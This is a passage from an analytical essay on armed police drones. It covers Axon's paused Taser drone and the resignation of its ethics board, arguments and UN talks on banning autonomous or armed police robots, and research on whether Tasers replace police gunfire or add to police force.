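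These arguments are stronger against general sale than against the pilot. A few cities with a public vote, a supervisor's lock-out and published video would have controlled their Taser drones far more tightly than most departments control the Tasers they already have. Officers in the worst departments already carry guns. The case against even a pilot depends on two claims: that officers would use the drone on people they would not otherwise have shot, and that a successful pilot would lead to general sale whether or not policing had improved. The research the board reviewed doesn't settle the first. The second seems likely to outside observers as well, since Axon was developing the module to sell it. Friedman said the second was the concern some members could not overcome, because they could not trust such uneven police departments with the product, however well it was designed.

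The board voted on the assumption that Axon would implement every safeguard, so the eight members who voted no were rejecting the ideal pilot. Another safeguard would probably not have changed the result, because they objected to the condition of American policing.

For the same reason, their position differs from a permanent ban, which would keep armed drones away from even a well-run police force. The nine authors oppose the technology "unless and until" there are better systems for police accountability, transparency and oversight. The board's majority could in principle change their minds if policing improved, but they did not say how much improvement would be enough. Without some test, such as a minimum standard for investigating misconduct, the two positions could have the same effect for decades. The board did want firearms on the drones and autonomous force ruled out under all conditions.

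The calculation also depends on the country. In the most recent year of data then available, police killed eleven people in Germany and three in England and Wales. A Taser drone could prevent very few deaths there, yet the plan would have allowed pilots in Britain and the European Union.

### The announcement and the resignations

Axon announced its plan for schools less than three weeks after the vote, before the board had explained its reasons to the company. The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated drones as a response or proposed safeguards for them.

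Axon told board members about the plan shortly before announcing it. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce it without the consultation that the board's operating principles required. Members thought body armour and closed doors made the idea impractical. They also objected to the network of cameras it depended on, because the board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Research that Friedman and colleagues cite suggests that schools often use surveillance to punish minor misbehaviour, and that Black students are four times more likely to attend a heavily monitored school.

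Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June 2022. They acknowledged in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that their role was only advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They said they were leaving because the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and because many of them felt it was "trading on the tragedy" of the shootings in Uvalde and in Buffalo, New York. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago, had voted for the pilot but also resigned. She told The Record that the school plan seemed like an emotional response that nobody had fully thought through.

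Smith announced a pause the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Associated Press). He said he had announced the drone to "initiate a conversation", and he called it unfortunate that board members had left before Axon could hear and address their technical questions. He had already rejected the charge of exploiting the shootings, arguing that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. In a longer version of the statement, he conceded that the company's passion for stopping mass shootings had led it "to move quickly" (Government Fleet, 2022, *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*).

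His complaint about the technical questions is not very convincing, because he could have heard them by waiting a few weeks. Friedman told Balsamo that school shootings were a crisis, but that even on Axon's most optimistic schedule the drones were a couple of years away, so there was no reason to hurry the announcement.

### The council that replaced the board

The board disbanded soon afterwards. In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in the United States, and Axon (2022) announced a British branch the following month. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists fifteen members, including community leaders, prison reform campaigners, a civil rights lawyer and several academics. They know a lot about the people police use force on. But the list includes no engineer or computer scientist, although the old board had included one who could question Axon's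 technical claims.

The council gives its views on "a limited number of early stage products per year", and Axon does not describe any power to block a product. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive led it. In 2026, an Axon employee still managed the council. That employee's job also includes supporting national policy changes that would help Axon get less-lethal weapons to police faster, which fits poorly with managing a council meant to question those weapons.

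Outsiders cannot easily judge what the council has achieved. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles, and Axon would not make members available for interviews or say whether they were advising it on armed drones. Axon later released a year-end report for 2023. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that wanted Axon to abandon the drones, complained that Smith had not committed to following the council's advice.

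One of the old board's safeguards survives as company policy. Axon's *2025 Responsibility Report* (2025) promises that its robots "never make autonomous decisions to use force". Its listed principles do not include a firing lock-out, an operator at the scene or a vote by elected lawmakers. The rooftop drones that Axon's president, Josh Isner, described in 2025 could therefore comply with these principles but fail the board's conditions for even a small pilot.

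### How far an ethics board can restrain a company

Before 2022 the board influenced Axon's products. In 2019 it advised that face recognition was too unreliable for police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. In 2020 the company accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations on a licence plate reader, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The members who resigned also counted the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data among their successes. These cases suggest that an ethics board can change products when the company is willing to listen. Taser drones were a harder test because Smith had wanted them for years.

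The board had no formal power to stop Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith. Axon had chosen its first members and paid them $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. The board's operating principles were promises by Axon, mainly to share information with the board and involve it early. In 2019 the members praised the company for keeping those promises fastidiously. When Axon broke one in 2022, the members could only protest or resign.

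The resignations did have an effect, since Axon paused the project within days and had still not shipped a Taser drone four years later. The protest may have contributed to the delay, though the technical problems could explain much of it. But the members who resigned could not repeat the protest, and they lost their access to Axon's plans. By 2023 their earlier reports seemed to have disappeared from the company's website.

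The old board also gave a conditional "no" to face recognition, asking for far greater accuracy and equal performance across races and genders. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, announced a field test with police in Edmonton, Canada, and said that the technology had become significantly more accurate. The test does not necessarily contradict the board's advice, but Axon now decides for itself whether the technology is ready, with "insights" from its council. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that he was concerned about the lack of public debate, testing and expert vetting. Axon could likewise decide for itself that policing has improved enough for Taser drones.

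Even a board with a veto would bind only one company. The majority had feared that Axon's entry would attract competitors, but Mithril put drones with pepper weapons into a Florida school while Axon was still exploring the idea. This supports the argument that a careful company should have gone first and set a standard, although nothing would have obliged Mithril to follow it.

Skydio, whose drones Axon will soon distribute to police, has also become more permissive. In June 2026 the EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, had called it "misguided" for a technology company to decide how customers may use its drones. Bry was answering a question about the military, so his remark does not show what Skydio would allow police to do, but it does show that a company can abandon its own restrictions on use as easily as it adopted them.

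Ryan Calo, a law professor who served on Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop", because commercial pressure can override a commitment that nobody can enforce. Much of the United States has no such backstop. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many lawmakers and residents are only now realising that no law protects them from armed police drones and robots.

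## The case for banning armed police robots

Some opponents of armed police robots want to ban only machines that decide by themselves to use force. Others would also ban a Taser drone that an officer flies by hand. Much of this disagreement comes from their reasons for wanting a ban. Opponents who object to a machine deciding to hurt a person need only a ban on autonomous force, but those who worry that police will use these weapons too often have little reason to exempt the ones an officer controls.

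### A machine that decides to hurt someone

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, warned the UN Human Rights Council about autonomous weapons in 2013, when he was its expert on unlawful killings. He thought that anyone who takes a life should have to weigh its worth and bear responsibility for the decision, which a machine cannot do. Human Rights Watch builds on his work, arguing that software cannot grasp what a death means and has no compassion to restrain it. Software also treats a person as a set of data points, which its developers chose before anyone knew who that person would be.

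Human Rights Watch's argument from dignity would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. The organisation also doubts that software could read a suspect's intentions or talk somebody into giving up, but better software might weaken those objections. Heyns made a similar argument from dignity in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He considered a case in which human rights might seem to favour autonomous weapons, and concluded that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even then.

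Insisting on a human pilot is hard to defend when the attack is in a school. If an autonomous drone could reliably stop the attacker ten seconds sooner than a human pilot, children could die because of the delay. They too have dignity and a right to life, and the attacker would probably survive the drone's shock.

The dignity argument is also weaker when the weapon is a Taser, because Human Rights Watch bases it almost entirely on killing. Someone who survives a shock can complain, sue and receive an apology. The objection to treating people as data points still applies, because the software would do that whether the weapon fired bullets or Taser probes. But people already accept some automatic pain, such as the shock an electric fence gives whoever touches it. A fence, however, stays in one place, where people can see it and keep away, while a drone picks out a person and goes after them.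 Dignity therefore counts against autonomous less-lethal force, but it seems too weak by itself to outweigh saving many lives.

Heyns thought the problem extended to less-lethal weapons. His 2014 report to the UN General Assembly relied on the right to personal security as well as the right to life, and he insisted that even force unlikely to kill must be the minimum the situation requires. He warned in the report, quoted by Common Dreams (2014), that officials may trust the "less lethal" label and fail to check whether they are using too much force. Heyns (2017) also suggested dropping "lethal" from the usual term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" so that the term would cover police machines with less-lethal weapons.

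The philosopher Peter Asaro points out in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016) that the state lets police use violence only in certain circumstances, to keep the peace and protect people from an immediate threat. His related paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, asks whether robots of the foreseeable future could meet the legal and moral requirements for police force, and how automation might affect racial discrimination in the use of force. These questions apply to a Taser as much as to a gun, because in both cases somebody has to judge whether the force is justified. But an objection based on robots' current limitations supports a ban only until robots overcome them.

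None of this rules out a drone whose operator understands the situation and really decides whether to use force. But the dignity argument could apply to Axon's planned rooftop drones if the officer had time only to approve the target the software chose. As Roff and Moyes argued in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), pressing a button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not real control.

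Heyns objected to remotely controlled police drones for a more practical reason. He said such a drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people in need, according to the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* (2014). Enemark (2021), in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, explains that an officer on the scene can push someone back with a palm, hold an arm, put on handcuffs or accept a surrender, but a remote officer with only an armed drone may have nothing milder than an electric shock or a chemical spray.

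This objection applies no matter how carefully the operator decides. It is weaker if the drone accompanies officers instead of replacing them, as Axon's ethics board required for the pilot program, or if officers would otherwise fire a gun.

### From rare emergencies to routine policing

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes armed police drones mainly because it expects their use to spread. When Axon announced its plan in June 2022 to stop school shootings with Taser drones, the group predicted that police would also fly them over protests and shopping districts, and shock people for vandalism, petty theft or running away from the drone.

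The main precedent in the case for a ban is the Stingray, a device that imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their location. It was meant for foreign battlefields and came to the United States as a tool against terrorism. Police then used it to catch immigrants and a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. *Crime forecasting* reports its use in 23 states and Washington, DC.

Agencies have also put unarmed drones to new uses. In May 2020 the US border agency diverted a Predator, a large drone that the military also uses, from a routine patrol of the Canadian border to Minneapolis. It circled for about three hours above protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Thirty-five members of Congress objected that such surveillance could frighten people away from protesting. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* cites a count of at least 559 municipal police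 departments that had acquired drones by that year. Some jurisdictions said that drones helped them document road accidents faster or resolve calls without sending an officer.

These examples show that police find new uses for equipment they own, but most of those uses are harmless, and all involve surveillance. Abuse of an armed drone should be easier to detect than abuse of phone tracking, which police can do without the owner knowing, because someone shocked by a drone knows it at once and may have witnesses. The hand-held Taser, whose misuse worried the majority of Axon's ethics board, is a closer precedent for armed drones.

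Companies were selling armed drones for use against crowds years before anyone proposed them for schools, so police would not have to discover that use themselves. In 2014 the South African company Desert Wolf offered mining companies a drone called the Skunk for responding to striking workers. It has four barrels that can fire pepper balls or solid plastic balls. Police in Lucknow, India, reportedly bought five of them the next year, and a senior officer said they could shower pepper powder on "an unruly mob". A French manufacturer exhibited a drone launcher for up to 18 tear gas grenades, Enemark reports. The Intercept's *Specter of Drones Firing Tear Gas on Crowds Worries Human Rights Group* (2015) described research that found companies around the world promoting such remote-controlled devices, including some that could flood a prison with tear gas.

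Police can also improvise, as they did in Dallas in July 2016, when they put explosive on a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The Future of Life Institute quoted Ryan Calo, who later served on Axon's board, as saying then that the time to worry was if such use became routine. Killing by robot does not seem to have become routine in American policing since, so its spread isn't inevitable.

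The usual reply is that rules can prevent it, such as those the ethics board designed for its pilot. A ban is also only a rule, and lawmakers can repeal it, but outsiders can enforce it more easily. Anyone can see whether a police drone carries a weapon, but to enforce a rule that allows the weapon only in an emergency, somebody has to examine each incident, often relying on what the officers say about it.

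There will also be pressure to relax a narrow rule. Mass shootings are rare, so the armed drones a department has paid for will sit idle almost all the time. Mithril's chief executive has suggested using its drones on a student with a knife. That may be reasonable, because a knife can kill, but it already goes beyond stopping a shooter.

The risk that armed drones will spread to other uses is greatest when police own them and can fly them anywhere. Drones kept in boxes inside a school are less likely to be used at a protest, although staff could still use them on students for less serious reasons. This risk is therefore a stronger argument for banning police ownership than for banning all drones installed in schools, and it applies equally to remotely operated and autonomous weapons.

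### Force without risk to the user

Opponents also argue that people use force more readily when it puts them in no danger. The EFF fears that a drone will make shocking someone feel like a video game. The Future of Life Institute's commentary on Dallas likewise warned that low risk to the user could make robot-delivered weapons routine.

The main counterargument, from the same commentary, is that officers who believe they are in danger may panic and shoot when they don't need to. Enemark develops this argument, noting that police have sometimes shot people reaching for a phone because an officer feared it was a gun. A remote operator has no reason to fear for their own life and can wait to see what the object is. UN standards call for shields, helmets and protective vests partly so that police will have less need for weapons. In Northern Ireland, police used force far less often after they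 received body-length shields and fireproof overalls.

The Northern Irish example is encouraging, but a shield only protects an officer, while an armed drone also adds a new way to hurt people. An unarmed drone with a camera and loudspeaker would also keep the officer safe, so the example supports using one at least as well as it supports adding a Taser.

The two effects probably dominate in different situations. If a suspect has a gun and officers would otherwise shoot, an operator out of danger could use a Taser instead, which may well cause less harm. If somebody merely refuses to leave a building, officers without a drone would have to talk to them or approach them, and a drone makes it tempting to do neither. Enemark warns that remote officers may use the force available to them when the situation calls for something milder. This case for a ban therefore depends on how well rules can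 restrict armed drones to people police would otherwise have shot.

### Who would ban what

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, the campaign of 270 organisations it co-founded, are working for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch says the treaty should cover policing as well as war. Its proposed ban refers to applying force to people, so it would cover an autonomous Taser drone even if the Taser never killed anyone. It would not cover Mithril's drones as long as their human pilots really choose the target and decide when to fire.

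In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the UN expert on freedom of assembly, recommended that police using advanced technology at protests "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recounts. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. Using an autonomous robot armed with pepper gel would go against the experts' recommendation, but the committee's wording might not cover it because it refers to lethal force.

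In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that countries prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to apply force against people. Its recommendation concerns war and does not cover remotely operated weapons.

The EFF wants the widest ban on armed police machines. It opposes any weapon, lethal or less-lethal, on any police robot or drone, whether remote-controlled or autonomous. In 2021, the International Association of Chiefs of Police held much the same position on drones. Its policy was that they "shall not be equipped with weapons of any kind". The chiefs worried that armed drones would turn the public against unarmed ones. As Enemark observes, that reason would lose its force if public opinion changed.

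Some roboticists go further and refuse to work with police at all. *No Justice, No Robots* (Williams and Haring, 2023) supports a 2020 open letter that called for this.

Robot makers have promised much less than a ban. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The pledge is voluntary and does not cover machines designed as weapons from the start. Neither Axon nor Mithril signed it.

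### Where the UN talks stand

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons of war. By 2025, at least 129 countries supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. But members of the convention decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to opposition from the United States and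 Russia. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both disappeared from the text overnight. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed less favourably.

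Even a strong agreement there might do little about police robots. The talks concern "lethal" systems, and the conference's drafts mostly dealt with the law of armed conflict. Chile and Amnesty International raised human rights at the 2016 meeting, but countries have kept their focus on war. Human Rights Watch wants negotiations in a forum that can decide by vote, and a treaty that explicitly covers policing.

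Rules for war do not automatically apply to the police. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids riot-control chemicals such as tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use them, without clearly defining the "types and quantities" allowed. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise ban a machine in war but leave it legal for police to use.

### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries about military AI. Respondents rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images, and three involved lethal force. Within each group, the uses differed in how much they left to the machine.

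Respondents in every country rated the non-lethal uses higher on average. They gave the lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89). It averaged 4.15 in Germany and 4.65 in Italy.

The same people agreed much more strongly with the general principle that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Average agreement in Britain, France, Germany and Italy was above 6 out of 7. Many respondents evidently make an exception for a defensive weapon in war, or did not think of the principle when they rated the weapon. Campaigners therefore can't assume that people who endorse human control in general will support a ban on a particular machine.

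The survey had no questions about policing, so it cannot show whether people would accept armed police robots. Its non-lethal uses were analysing images, recommending evacuation routes and jamming enemy communications, none of which involves force against people. The low rating for the autonomous weapon could reflect discomfort with killing or with a machine hurting anyone. A Taser drone would be acceptable to people with the first concern but not the second. To find out which concern people have, researchers would have to ask about the same Taser drone with and without a human decision to fire, and about its use on a school shooter and on a protester.

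## Do less-lethal weapons replace gunfire or add to police force?

Supporters and opponents of Taser drones disagree about whether police would use them instead of guns or instead of talking. No armed police drone has a field record that could settle this, so the best evidence comes from police forces that gave their officers hand-held Tasers, and there isn't much of it. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, screened 4,510 records on efforts to reduce police use of force and complaints in the United States. Only 18 studies met their standard, and just one of those tested weapons such as Tasers.

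### Chicago gives patrol officers Tasers

Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers in Chicago carried Tasers. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every patrol car. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants and field training officers, who already had Tasers. If crime and other influences affected both groups equally, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the Tasers. The data covered 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, of which 733 involved firearms.

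In the first two and a half years, the Tasers raised patrol officers' total use of force by an estimated 10%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so the estimate is uncertain. Patrol officers used somewhat less low-level force, such as painful holds, but they did not use their guns less.

In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers. The manufacturer's training materials now covered health risks and officers' legal liability. Ba and Grogger estimate that from then on the Tasers reduced total force by 14%. Patrol officers' rate had risen from 2.59 incidents per 100 officers a month before the Tasers to 3.12, and it then fell to 2.63, still slightly above its starting level. The estimated reduction comes from comparing them with sergeants, whose rate kept rising, and assuming that patrol officers would otherwise have followed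 the same trend. Sergeants also went through the retraining, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

The finding on guns is weaker than it looks, because the published margin of error for the years after the retraining runs from a fall of nearly 90% in firearm use to a rise of more than 20%. The margin for the earlier period is more informative because it rules out a fall of more than about a sixth. Ba and Grogger (2019), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, again found no decrease, but they could easily have missed a modest one.

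After March 2010, Taser incidents among patrol officers rose from 0.02 to 0.55 per 100 officers a month. Before then, the same officers had used firearms at a rate of 0.05. Even if Tasers had replaced all of that firearm use, this would explain less than a tenth of the new Taser use. In the remaining incidents, officers would otherwise have used something milder than a gun, or no force at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Use of Less-than-Lethal Weapons* (2025) also notes that police regularly use such weapons on crowds and people resisting arrest, where shooting might not be justified.

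Ba and Grogger plausibly suggest that officers may use a Taser because it can end an encounter faster than persuasion and exposes them to less risk than a struggle. Some researchers call overuse of this kind "lazy cop syndrome". Chicago's records are a poor test of whether this happens, because officers often did not have to report incidents they resolved by talking.

### Trials in London and Las Vegas

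The City of London Police, which covers the capital's business district, took part in a randomised trial from June 2016 to June 2017. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 shifts and compared them with 400 shifts without one. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports that officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on the shifts without Tasers. Their colleagues on the same shifts, who had no Taser, used force 19% more often. The increase across the whole police force was 23%, the figure Axon's ethics board cited.

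Officers fired a Taser only twice during the year, so nearly all the extra force was of other kinds, such as handcuffing or restraint. Ariel and colleagues think that the sight of the weapon made people more aggressive and that officers responded in kind, and they recommend that police consider hiding it. Assaults on officers doubled from three to six and complaints fell from nine to five, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

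The researchers randomised shifts but not which officers carried a Taser. Friedman and colleagues point out that more aggressive officers may have signed up for Taser training first. That could explain much of the 48%, but it explains the 19% less easily, unless one aggressive officer changes how a whole shift behaves.

Evidence from London also can't show whether Tasers replace gunfire, because British police hardly ever shoot. In 2022/23, police in England and Wales recorded 33,351 uses of Tasers and similar devices and 11 firearm discharges, according to *The compounding effect*, a study of police deployment and force.

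The Las Vegas experiment is the most favourable to Tasers. Researchers put 64 officers, half of them carrying Tasers, through training scenarios. When the suspect's resistance was potentially lethal, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers fired their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 with them. Tasers made no difference when the suspect resisted only passively, which goes against the fear that officers will turn to them too readily. But the officers knew that researchers were watching and that they couldn't be hurt, and an officer facing a real knife may not trust a Taser.

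### Evidence that Tasers prevent some shootings

The best recent evidence that less-lethal weapons replace gunfire comes from changes in court rulings on Tasers. American federal appeals courts differ on when using a Taser counts as excessive force, and they sometimes change their position. In *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force*, Monroe, Hatz and Eck (2025) compared fatal police shootings before and after such changes, with places where the law had not changed as controls. Police shot and killed more people where courts became stricter about Tasers.

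That is what one would expect if officers who hesitate to use a Taser sometimes use a gun instead. But there are only about a dozen regional appeals courts, so a few unusual places could produce the result. A strict ruling may also come when police in the region are already under scrutiny for other reasons. Similarly, a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2023) reports that departments whose own rules gave officers more freedom to use force had fewer fatal shootings. Restricting Tasers reduced Taser use, with no clear change in the number of injured suspects.

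Tasers can also cause shootings. Vaughn, Greene and Klinger (2023), in *Revenge Effects and Electronic Control Weapons*, present numerous cases in which they conclude that officers fired their guns only because a Taser was present. For example, an officer might move close enough to use a Taser and, when it fails, be within reach of a knife. APM Reports (2019) found more than 250 fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2017 that followed an ineffective Taser shot, about one in twelve of all fatal police shootings in those years. In more than 100 of them, the person became more aggressive after the Taser was fired. Many of these people might have died anyway, because police may try a Taser first in the encounters most likely to end in gunfire.

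Officers describe both effects. In interviews for *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force*, they credited Tasers with sparing people they could have justified shooting. But the belief that Tasers are safe led young, inexperienced officers to use them excessively.

Tasers therefore probably replace some gunfire and add a larger number of lesser uses of force. Their effects may also depend on how many officers carry them. In an economics thesis, Podratsky found that issuing Tasers to a select group of officers cut officer injuries from unarmed assaults by 38%, but issuing them to all patrol officers eliminated that reduction. This is a student thesis, and it measures injuries to officers rather than force against suspects, but it suggests that the results of a narrow programme don't reliably predict those of a general rollout.

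### Injuries and deaths from Tasers

Published estimates of the injury risk from Tasers vary widely. The 2025 review *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* lists four comparisons between Tasers and all other police force. In three, people hit by a Taser had between 0.13 and 0.35 times the injury risk of people subjected to other force. In the fourth, they had nearly 14 times the risk.

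These differences arise partly because researchers disagree about whether the small puncture wounds from Taser probes are injuries. Ba and Grogger cite a study in which 81% of people hit by Tasers had injuries if punctures counted and 32% if they did not. In Chicago, where punctures mostly did not count, police recorded injuries to suspects in 37% of Taser incidents, 58% of firearm incidents and 22% of incidents involving intermediate force, which included pepper spray and dogs. Tasers therefore look safer than guns but not safer than the milder force they often replace.

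Serious injuries are much rarer. A 2026 case report, *Removal of an Embedded Taser Probe in the Glans Penis*, gives an estimate that 0.25% to 1% of Taser uses lead to an emergency visit or hospital stay. It also warns of complications when probes hit the eyes, face, skull or groin.

Adopting Tasers seems to protect officers more reliably than suspects. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, reports a comparison of seven agencies that used Tasers or similar weapons with six that did not, in which the weapons were associated with 70% fewer officer injuries and 40% fewer suspect injuries. In Chicago, officers' risk of injury per incident fell, but researchers detected no change in the injury rate among civilians or the number of civilians injured. If police use force more often, more people can get hurt even when the injury rate per incident falls.

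Deaths are harder to count. Reuters found 1,081 people who died after police hit them with a Taser between 1983 and 2017. The Associated Press and its partners found more than 1,000 deaths after any kind of less-lethal force from 2012 to 2021. The Congressional Research Service, which cites both counts, notes that federal data on these weapons are scarce. Neither count measures how many people the weapons killed, because someone who dies after a shock may also have taken drugs, had heart disease, hit their head in a fall or struggled for breath under several officers. A medical examiner has to decide which of these mattered. Counting every death that follows a shock exaggerates the Taser's role, but relying on examiners' findings may understate it.

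Ba and Grogger cite an estimate of more than two million Taser discharges by 2017. Even if the Taser caused every death in the Reuters count, that is at most about one death per 1,850 discharges. If these figures are roughly right, Tasers that prevent one fatal shooting per thousand discharges save more lives than they take. Deaths from the shock alone are therefore not enough to make the case against replacing guns with Tasers. That case also depends on the pain and injury to the other 999 people, many of whom the police would not have shot, and on any shootings that follow a failed shock.

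### Pepper spray indoors and around children

Pepper spray has a better injury record than Tasers. In three comparisons in the 2025 review, people sprayed by police had 0.08 to 0.31 times the injury risk of people who experienced other kinds of force. Another comparison found about three times as much injury from Tasers as from spray. The National Institute of Justice (2011) also reported that spray can significantly reduce injuries to suspects, although not in every agency.

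These figures are of little use for judging a drone in a classroom because they cover injuries to the person police wanted to stop, not the effects on students locked in with the irritant. Children breathe more air for their body weight than adults and have narrower airways, so the same concentration may affect them more.

The research on Tasers has a similar gap, because the Chicago data exclude incidents involving juveniles. Supporters of school drones therefore rely on a safety record that comes largely from adults. Mithril could fill part of the gap without exposing anyone by firing its irritant in closed, empty classrooms. It could then publish how much stays in the air after one shot and after several, and how long the air takes to clear.

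### What carries over to a drone

Research on hand-held Tasers has found that police use a convenient weapon far more often than they would have used a gun. This probably applies to drones too, because a drone operator would have the same reasons to fire. Unless strict rules prevent it, drones will probably add at least as much low-level force per deployment as hand-held Tasers do.

If the sight of a weapon does make people more aggressive, a drone carrying a Taser may provoke aggression or panic too. Ariel and colleagues could recommend a concealed holster, but a Taser mounted under a drone hovering in front of someone is hard to conceal. The person would probably attack the drone, though, and not an officer.

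The evidence on failed shots applies less directly to drones, because if a drone's Taser fails, the operator can back the drone away and try again. Many of the shootings that APM Reports documented might have ended differently if nobody had been within the person's reach. This benefit disappears if officers are standing next to the drone, or if the person attacks someone else nearby.

Falls may cause worse injuries when the weapon is on a drone. An officer at the scene can wait until somebody steps away from a staircase, and can give first aid. A remote operator may not see the stairs or the edge of a platform on a narrow video feed, and may also miss signs that a person is especially vulnerable. The Chicago Police Department's draft *Taser Use Incidents* (2025) restricts Taser use on anyone who appears to be at greater risk of serious injury or death, a rule that can be applied only if somebody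 can see that risk.

Repeated shocks are another concern. *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, a volunteer study of the TASER 10, links use at greater distances, including from drones, to longer exposure to the current. The safety record comes mostly from short shocks with an officer ready to handcuff the person.

None of this research covers ramming. In Chicago, 41% of suspects were injured when the highest force used was a punch, kick, baton or impact round, but an aircraft hitting someone at 60 miles per hour is a different kind of blow. Mithril would have to test ramming on crash dummies, including one the size of a child, and measure the forces on the head and neck at the speeds its pilots use.

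### Has the TASER 10 closed the gap?

Project ION was meant to make up for the short range of the Taser 7. The TASER 10, which Axon released in early 2023, adds 20 feet of range. By the police rule of thumb for sprinting speed, that gives an officer facing somebody with a knife about 1.4 more seconds, perhaps enough to fire again after a miss. After an early evaluation, Axon also raised the darts' speed from about 175 to 205 feet per second to get through clothing better.

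The gap is therefore narrower for knives and similar weapons, which account for many of the cases where a Taser is a realistic alternative. More than 40% of fatal police shootings involve people without a gun, according to the Police Executive Research Forum's *Refining the Role of Less-Lethal Technologies* (2020). As with the Taser 7, though, officers may need to be closer than the TASER 10's maximum range. No independent studies appear to have examined whether departments that switched to the TASER 10 shoot fewer people.

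The hand-held weapon's longer range does little against a gun, which can kill from much further away. Project ION would therefore mostly be used to stop people with guns, or people behind cover whom officers cannot approach. These are difficult targets for a Taser drone. A person with a gun can shoot at the drone, and the shock could contract their muscles and make them pull the trigger. A department considering drones should first find out how many shootings it still has after issuing the longer-range hand-held weapon, because a drone could prevent only those.

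### A trial that could settle the question

A useful trial would compare three responses to calls about an armed person: an ordinary police response, the same response with an unarmed drone carrying a camera and loudspeaker, and the same response with a Taser drone. Without the unarmed drone for comparison, researchers could not tell whether any benefit came from the Taser or from officers keeping their distance and seeing more.

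Researchers would randomly assign the response by shift, and the same trained pilots would fly both kinds of drone, which avoids the problem with London's volunteers. They would count every eligible call, including those where the drone arrived late or never took off, and measure shots fired by police, all other force, and injuries to suspects, officers and bystanders. To avoid Chicago's reporting problem, independent reviewers would code force from video instead of relying on officers' forms. Axon's ethics board had already asked the company to give researchers data on targeting accuracy and use of force.

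A trial would have to be very large to show whether armed drones reduce shootings. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a 30% fall would take about 150 shootings in the comparison group. Chicago's patrol officers used firearms in about six incidents per 1,000 officers a year before they got Tasers, so each group would need the equivalent of 25,000 officers for a year. Detecting a 23% rise in total force, like the one in London, would take only about 1,100 officers per group. A pilot in a few cities, such as the one the board's minority wanted, could quickly show whether drones add force, but probably not whether they prevent gunfire. Testing that would take many large departments several years, and the study would have to start before armed drones go on general sale, while some departments still have none. Researchers could also count how often officers point guns at people, which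 would give earlier results because it happens more often, but it is only a rough substitute for counting shootings.

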